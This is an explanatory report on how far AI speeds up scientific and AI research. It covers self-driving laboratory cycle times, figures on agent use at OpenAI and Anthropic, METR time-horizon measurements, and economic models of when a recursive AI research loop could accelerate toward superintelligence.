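The next table breaks down one A-Lab cycle for a target that needs 1,000 °C. The heating time is calculated from the published settings, in which the furnace warms at two degrees a minute to 300 °C, then faster to 1,000 °C, and stays there for four hours. The paper also gives nine minutes for mixing and eight for the X-ray scan. The other times are assumptions, including five hours for the furnace to cool and 30 minutes for planning, the time Gemini took to plan its 384 experiments.

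| Stage | Minutes | Share of cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 30 | 3.5% |
| Preparation: weighing, mixing, drying | 60 | 7.0% |
| Reaction: heating and cooling | 734 | 85.9% |
| Measurement: grinding, loading, X-ray scan | 20 | 2.3% |
| Analysis | 10 | 1.2% |
| Total | 854 | 100% |

Making planning instant would shorten the cycle from 14.2 to 13.7 hours. Replacing a person who needs an eight-hour day to plan would have saved much more, about 35 per cent of the cycle, but a laboratory can make that saving only once. Some laboratories have already removed the remaining half hour of planning too. The materials company Radical AI, which can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, plans new experiments while still measuring the previous ones, its chief executive told Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*.

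The A-Lab could fit at most 28 successive cycles of 14.2 hours into its 17 days. AlphaGo Zero, with a new batch of games every 22 minutes, would have completed about 1,100 cycles in that time. The A-Lab's four furnaces can heat 32 samples at once, which increases the number of results per cycle but not the number of times it can use earlier results to choose the next experiment.

A better planner still saves a lot of time if it needs fewer cycles. With an acceleration factor of 6, a search that would have taken 60 cycles over 36 days takes 10 cycles over about six days.

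Other steps can take longer than the reaction itself. At Ginkgo, a protein reaction usually took 20 hours, but the six rounds averaged about a month each, so one reaction took up about 3 per cent of a round. Much of the rest was spent running dozens of plates through shared equipment and on human work such as buying new ingredients and fixing unreliable ones. At Molecule.one, planning took 30 minutes, less than a thousandth of the month from the first idea to the confirmed reaction. Eliminating both the planning and the three days spent finding the idea would have shortened the project by only about 10 per cent.

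Hypotheses are already easier to generate than to test. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast. According to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, they chose hypotheses involving five amino acids for testing, and people still did some of the physical work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and often gives only a partial answer, with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing.

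Switching to a different kind of experiment can take even longer. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting them takes extensive engineering. Their system designs the laboratory's layout, builds a simulated copy of it and develops the skills its robots need. They tested the whole process by making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals. If the system works for many kinds of experiment, it could save far more time than faster planning would.

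### What comes back to AI

Laboratory results can speed up AI itself by improving its hardware or by supplying training data.

Several companies are working on hardware. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers started with $300 million, works with chip makers on removing heat from chips, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025). In December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to test materials, including coolants and packaging, in Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories, according to Newsroom America. These announcements describe funding and plans but no results.

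This route is also slow. Rock-Torcivia cites an estimate that developing a new material normally takes 10 to 20 years and that AI could cut this to one or two years in some cases. A two-year cycle would still be more than 3,000 times as long as the five-hour cycle in which Cursor updates its coding agent. The founders of Discovered Materials, a start-up looking for chip materials, expect to find something industrially useful in less than a year. However, Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that when the founders gave leading AI models five open problems in materials science, the models made little progress after several days on each.

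Data can return much sooner. Periodic Labs' founders argue that the internet is finite and that experiments can supply data it lacks. The protein project alone produced almost 150,000 data points, which Smith and colleagues consider enough for reinforcement learning. Failed experiments can also be useful. Three of the A-Lab's failures probably came from errors in the calculated stability of the targets, so they help show where to correct the database used for its predictions.

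But a model trained on data about protein mixtures mainly learns about protein mixtures. The data might help it design better biology experiments, which would close a loop within biology. It's much less clear that they would help it design chips or train its successor. The cheaper protein, the new drug reactions and the yeast findings have little direct use in building AI. They contribute to AI progress mostly through the revenue they bring in and whatever general skill at planning experiments a model can learn from them.

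## AI systems doing AI research

AI research avoids many of these delays because most of its experiments run on computers. AlphaEvolve and AIDE² already automate parts of it, but only where a program can score the result. AI companies now give a much wider range of work to coding agents, which often start other agents to help. This makes the whole company part of the loop, since a better model can do more of the research for the next one.

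AI companies publish many figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Some, such as lines of code, are easy to count but only loosely connected to progress. Measures of how fast the models improve track progress much more closely, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### Which parts of the research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a classification by the research group Epoch AI. The table also shows the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own. These rates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) and two news articles about it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских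 задач* (2026).

| Phase | Examples | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue | No figure; agents do very little of this |
| Design | Research ideas, engineering plans | No figure |
| Build | Code, datasets | Research infrastructure 43%, training and test environments 29%, code for running finished models 25% |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware | Monitoring a training run 79%, launching one 35% |
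| Analyse | Experiments, models | 58% |
| Communicate | Findings, status, decisions | 69% |

In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did much more monitoring and technical troubleshooting, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder. (Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when further training makes it more useful.)

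High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' written output. By itself, this is weak evidence that the agents did little planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue.

### Counting code and agent time

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

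By OpenAI's own measurement, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, its agents had worked fewer total hours than its people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. That is about 46 hours of agent work a day, or nearly two agents running day and night for each researcher.

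Spending rose just as quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October.

All of these figures except the one for code measure what goes into research rather than what comes out. A researcher who gives four agents the same problem and throws away three of the answers has used four times the agent time for one result. OpenAI's count of experiments comes a little closer to measuring progress. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

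### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Faster coding runs into the same limit as faster planning in a laboratory. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The researcher then works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

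This makes the eightfold increase in code puzzling. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, considered a case where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding and other work each took up half of the total time, no speedup in coding could more than double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be writing a lot of code that they would previously have done without. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

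Such work is useful, but engineers had left it undone, so it is probably worth less per line than the code they would have written anyway. A commenter on Kwa's post similarly argued that agents make product ideas easier to test, but that good ideas turn up about as often as before. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

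In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Even if this estimate is right, it means four times the progress only if the extra experiments are as informative as the ones researchers would have run first, and if there is enough computing power to run them all.

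People can also be wrong about their own speed. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their speed. The programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

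OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's members or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 per cent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The true figure is lower if the last people to join a team add less than the first. The questions were hypothetical, but the resulting estimate was much smaller than when people were asked how productive they felt.

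### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures are more informative than counts of code because they come from work that researchers wanted done. They are less exact than they look, however, because in the September report an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

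The mix of tasks may also have changed. Suppose agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing code for running models. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 52 per cent. If they then learn what agents are good at and make monitoring four-fifths of the total, the average rises to 68 per cent even though the agents haven't improved. The bias can also go the other way, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

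METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same set of tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

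The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

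Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

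There is a large gap between METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google is much shorter and grows more slowly. The two measurements use different models, tasks and estimates of human time, so the exact size of the gap means little, but these differences seem too small to explain all of it. Much of a company's work depends on undocumented details of its systems and on what a colleague really wants, which a self-contained test leaves out.

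### Controlled tests of research skills

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same program for training a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test compares models fairly, but the factor of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program left.

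METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found most of the easy improvements. Volunteers compete to train a language model to a set standard in the shortest time, and 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut this from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised entry from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while two older models made no real progress. METR roughly estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so Opus 4.8's gain would have cost them about $3,750. Stronger models have come out since, but a factor of 52 on an unoptimised program clearly doesn't carry over to one that experts have worked on for two years.

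Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the actual gap in about a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97 per cent.

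The result is impressive, but the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working one 40-hour week each would have had a tenth as many hours. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents test one idea after another and see at once which helped. The agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, so some of what they found was probably specific to the test.

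Another Anthropic experiment tested models' research judgement. The company searched records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

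The 64 per cent win rate makes the models look better than they are, because it covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten, a model with these win rates would make the better choice about 24 per cent of the time. It could still provide a useful second opinion if the researcher could tell when to listen to it.

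### Inventing something new

The AI company Prime Intellect tested whether models could invent something by having several of them look for better ways to train a model. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to existing proposals, so this time it cut off their internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked best all resembled already published ones.

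Writing a good paper requires more than finding a method. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both papers. The experiment was part of CRUX, a Princeton project that tests what AI can do. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the team recorded its predictions beforehand.

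The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders knew the subject better than almost anyone. A second model running in different software failed in the same ways. Still, two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer approaches similar to their own.

METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026).

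The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said their own idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

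These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea first in a long conversation. But the recollections suggest that agents have begun to contribute to the ideas behind leading models, even though agents do badly when they try to invent something alone.

### Whether the models are improving faster

If agents speed up research, the models should eventually improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. Epoch puts the gain for leading models since late 2024 at 14 points a year.

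OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, but this isn't good evidence of an acceleration, because the two versions use different benchmarks and cover different periods. Epoch AI's period also begins after progress had sped up. Epoch found a clear acceleration around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it may be smaller outside programming and mathematics.

The evidence for a recent acceleration is much stronger at Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that since October 2025 the company's models have gained points on its version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The analysis included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D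 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump rather than a faster trend.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI caused most of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by more than 50 per cent.

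Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. The comparison isn't exact, because staff also had some help from AI in the earlier period, but it shows that a large gain in individual productivity can lead to a much smaller gain in the pace of model improvement. The factor of 1.7 implied by the OpenAI staff's trade is much closer to the measured pace.

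Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing. The doubling is fairly credible because an independent group saw the data, but readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement about how much of it was due to AI.

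### Whether choosing problems is the scarce part

If agents can do most of the work of AI research but rarely have good ideas, their effect on progress depends heavily on how much progress relies on ideas. Anthropic argues that it relies on them less than people think. Major inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at this. Choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who leave the rest to agents can direct far more research.

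Amdahl's law gives some support to this argument. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and everything else becomes instant, research could run up to 20 times as fast with people still choosing every direction. The limit would be lower in practice because experiments take time.

The main objection is that the share of work is the wrong thing to measure. Choosing a problem takes little time, but a poor choice can waste months of work, even if agents do that work quickly. The speedrun's contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and 5 per cent of its ideas succeed, giving five improvements. Agents that can write the code for 1,000 experiments don't help, because the team can still run only 100. Better judgement that raises the success rate to 10 per cent doubles the number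 of improvements. Anthropic already seems close to this situation, since it says its staff now produce far more ideas than it can pursue.

Running many small experiments can partly replace good judgement. If a team tests ideas on models small enough to run 1,000 experiments, even a 2 per cent success rate gives 20 improvements. This works only if ideas that help small models also help large ones. The agents' solution to the supervision problem shows the risk, because it did very well in the experiment but didn't transfer cleanly. Judgement is therefore most valuable where small tests are misleading and large ones are too expensive to repeat.

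People also disagree about whether judgement will remain scarce. Anthropic suggests that it may be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in its next-step comparison fits this view. But reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than models at choosing ideas, but one of them had no confidence that this would last.

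The evidence so far fits Anthropic's argument about incremental work quite well. Its staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, so a company can apparently double its pace while people still choose the direction. The argument less clearly supports a further large acceleration. As agents take over the remaining engineering, people's choices become a larger share of the work that is left, and agents have done worst on tests of invention and judgement.

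## Mathematical models of when the loop accelerates

METR found that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the loop behind the speedup could keep accelerating on its own. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues study this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

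### The Jones equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. When researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, A doubles. The equation gives the improvement in A per year, written Ȧ:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. So 1 per cent more researchers produce λ per cent more improvement a year, and λ is below one if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

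Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

| β | Growth | Successive doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fades | 1, 2, 4, 8 years |
| 0 | Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 years |
| −0.5 | Accelerates | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 years |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration because progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power. The doublings in that row get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 3.4 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

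In industries from farming to semiconductors, β has been well above zero. Progress there stayed fairly steady only because the number of researchers kept growing. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the effect of extra researchers has to cancel the effect of rising difficulty:

λ · (growth rate of L) = β · (growth rate of A)

The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research. Economists call this ratio the return to research, written here as r. It is useful because λ and β are hard to measure separately, whereas both growth rates can be estimated from staff numbers and training records.

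### Adding AI to the research staff

In the model so far, only people do research. Cunningham and colleagues replace L with research effort, which combines people, AI agents and the computing power they use for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency affects AI capability, which now affects research effort, and this closes the loop.

Suppose efficiency improves by 1 per cent. This raises capability by k per cent. If each per cent of capability adds m per cent to research effort, effort rises by m · k per cent, and improvements arrive λ · m · k per cent faster. But the next improvements are also harder to find, which slows growth by β per cent. Growth speeds up only if λ · m · k is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

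r · m · k > 1

In words, the product of three quantities must exceed one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. This product is the loop gain, because a lasting 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by r per cent.

The condition for acceleration doesn't include full automation of research. Progress could accelerate while people still did part of the work, and it could fade even with AI doing all of it if r were low enough.

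### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score, so m becomes the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point.

For the return to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, with staff at leading companies growing two- to threefold and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For k, they compare models' ECI scores with the computation used in training and get about 6.5, so doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same number of points.

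These two values pass a rough check. Tripling efficiency should add 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points a year, and training computation, which has grown at least fourfold a year, should add another 9. The total of about 16 is close to the 14 and 16.4 points a year that Epoch AI and OpenAI measured.

If r is 1 and k is 6.5, the loop gain exceeds one when m is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.154. This means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

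The best available guess at the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 is right, and all of it came with those 16 points, then m is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop gain is then

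1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

Over a year, better algorithms add about 7.1 points, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.9. But they would have to triple it to keep up with rising difficulty.

A loop gain well below one can still produce a large and lasting speedup. As long as companies keep adding people and chips for experiments at the usual rate, a gain of 0.56 multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, even with training computation held fixed.

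### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and it is. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Return, r | Response of effort, m | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.10 | 0.087 | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 0.087 | 0.47 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 1 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
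| AI speeds up only human work, a third of research costs | 1 | 0.029 | 0.19 |

Epoch AI published the tenfold estimate in 2026. It counts improvements at every stage of training, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining. Replacing the threefold estimate with the tenfold one raises the loop gain from well below one to above one, so the growth of algorithmic efficiency is probably the most valuable number that AI companies could publish.

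Most other corrections lower the result. Staff probably overestimate their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research, because people who work faster still need computing power for their experiments. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the ECI score of another model. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If efficiency didn't speed up as much, the return to research is below one.

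On the other hand, m is an average over about a year and a half, and it seems to be rising. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model later told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, three times the earlier figure of four. If the newer model was less than about seven points better than the older one, each point added more than the required 15 per cent. Exaggeration by the same factor in both surveys would not change this ratio. But the surveys asked different groups different questions, so the comparison only suggests that the older average may be too low.

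Another way to estimate m avoids surveys. If companies spend their research budgets sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows how much a little more of it would help. The response of effort to capability, m, is then the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by how well extra capability substitutes for extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this substitution rate at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. At the higher rate, agents would have to take up just over half of all research spending for m to reach 0.154. At the lower rate, m would be only 0.15 even if agents took up the whole budget. No company publishes this share, and the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from combining two separate studies of different tasks and older models. However, a company could find the share in its accounts, which it can't do for staff productivity.

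The value of k might also change if computing power stopped growing. Much past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones, and some improvements may be worthless without larger runs. In an extreme version of this effect, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger computers. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods.

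### Why an earlier estimate favoured acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave a higher estimate of the loop's strength. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper examined what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if nobody added more chips.

Its simplest example has one artificial researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers, and the one after that needs 18. Two researchers take three months to write the six papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows because each doubling needs three times as many papers but only doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times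 as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and the total for infinitely many doublings is eight months.

Forethought summarises this with the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Under steady growth, this number equals the return to research, r. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above one.

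Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4 for image recognition software, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning with limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4 because they cover only efficiency, whereas software progress also gives AI new abilities and improves it after pretraining. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the past progress had happened while computing power was growing.

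Two differences explain most of the gap between this and the loop gain of 0.56. First, Forethought assumes full automation, so doubling the software doubles the research effort and m · k is 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate m · k at 0.56 for today's companies, where people still do much of the work. Second, they count computing power for experiments as part of research effort. Because this computing power has grown about as fast as efficiency, including it keeps their return to research at 1. Forethought first credits all progress to researchers, then lowers its figures to account for computing power.

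The two results are compatible, because the loop could be too weak to accelerate now but strong enough after full automation. But Forethought's range for r extends from below one to above one, and its adjustments are as large as the differences it is trying to measure. Forethought estimates that new abilities and later training stages could each double r, and that fixed hardware could halve it. None of these factors comes from a direct measurement.

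Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as good in under a year, and during that year the growth might be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

### Research that can't run in parallel

Even a return to research well above one might not be enough. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit, though the models so far allow it. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because people have to find, install and test improvements, and some tests can't begin until others end.

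Trammell adds a quantity called parallelisation technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide work and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts, the effort available and the effort that current tools can coordinate. If coordination improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it improves slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once, with no further acceleration.

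Historical estimates of r can't distinguish these cases, because companies have rarely had more researchers than they could coordinate. A value below one still rules out an explosion from software alone, but a value above one no longer guarantees it. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

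This limit applies much less to the quality of researchers than to their number. AI researchers may also get better at choosing what to try, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls "research taste" in its own model. Better choices speed up a project without adding more researchers to coordinate.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev derives nearly the same condition in a model that includes delays. His reproduction number is

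R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the feedback gain, which is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if none of the effect were lost. The factor χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and release and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. For the Jones equation with AI added, R equals r · m · k, which is the loop gain from before, with the same threshold of one.

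Burtsev's model shows more clearly how R can change over time. In his main scenarios, progress x runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current approach to AI). Difficulty is σ = 2/(1 − x), which grows without bound as x approaches 1. The fraction χ starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as AI takes over more of the process.

With a feedback gain of 3, R today is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the loop fades. When x reaches 0.2, χ has risen to 0.88 and σ to 2.5, so R is 3 × 0.88 / 2.5, or about 1.06, and the loop is just strong enough to amplify improvements. At x = 0.5, χ is 0.99 but σ is 4, and R has fallen back to about 0.75. R is above one only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30.

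The cycle time, τ, limits how fast the gains can grow. Burtsev sets it at half a year, and the limit is

ln(R) / τ

a year. For the peak value of 1.057, this is ln(1.057) / 0.5 = 0.11, or about 12 per cent a year. If R were 2, the limit would be a fourfold increase each year, because the improvement could double in each half-year cycle.

The next table gives Burtsev's results for different feedback gains. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level AI, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that level, at x = 0.8. The peak values of R are calculated from his formulas.

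| Feedback gain, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.28 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

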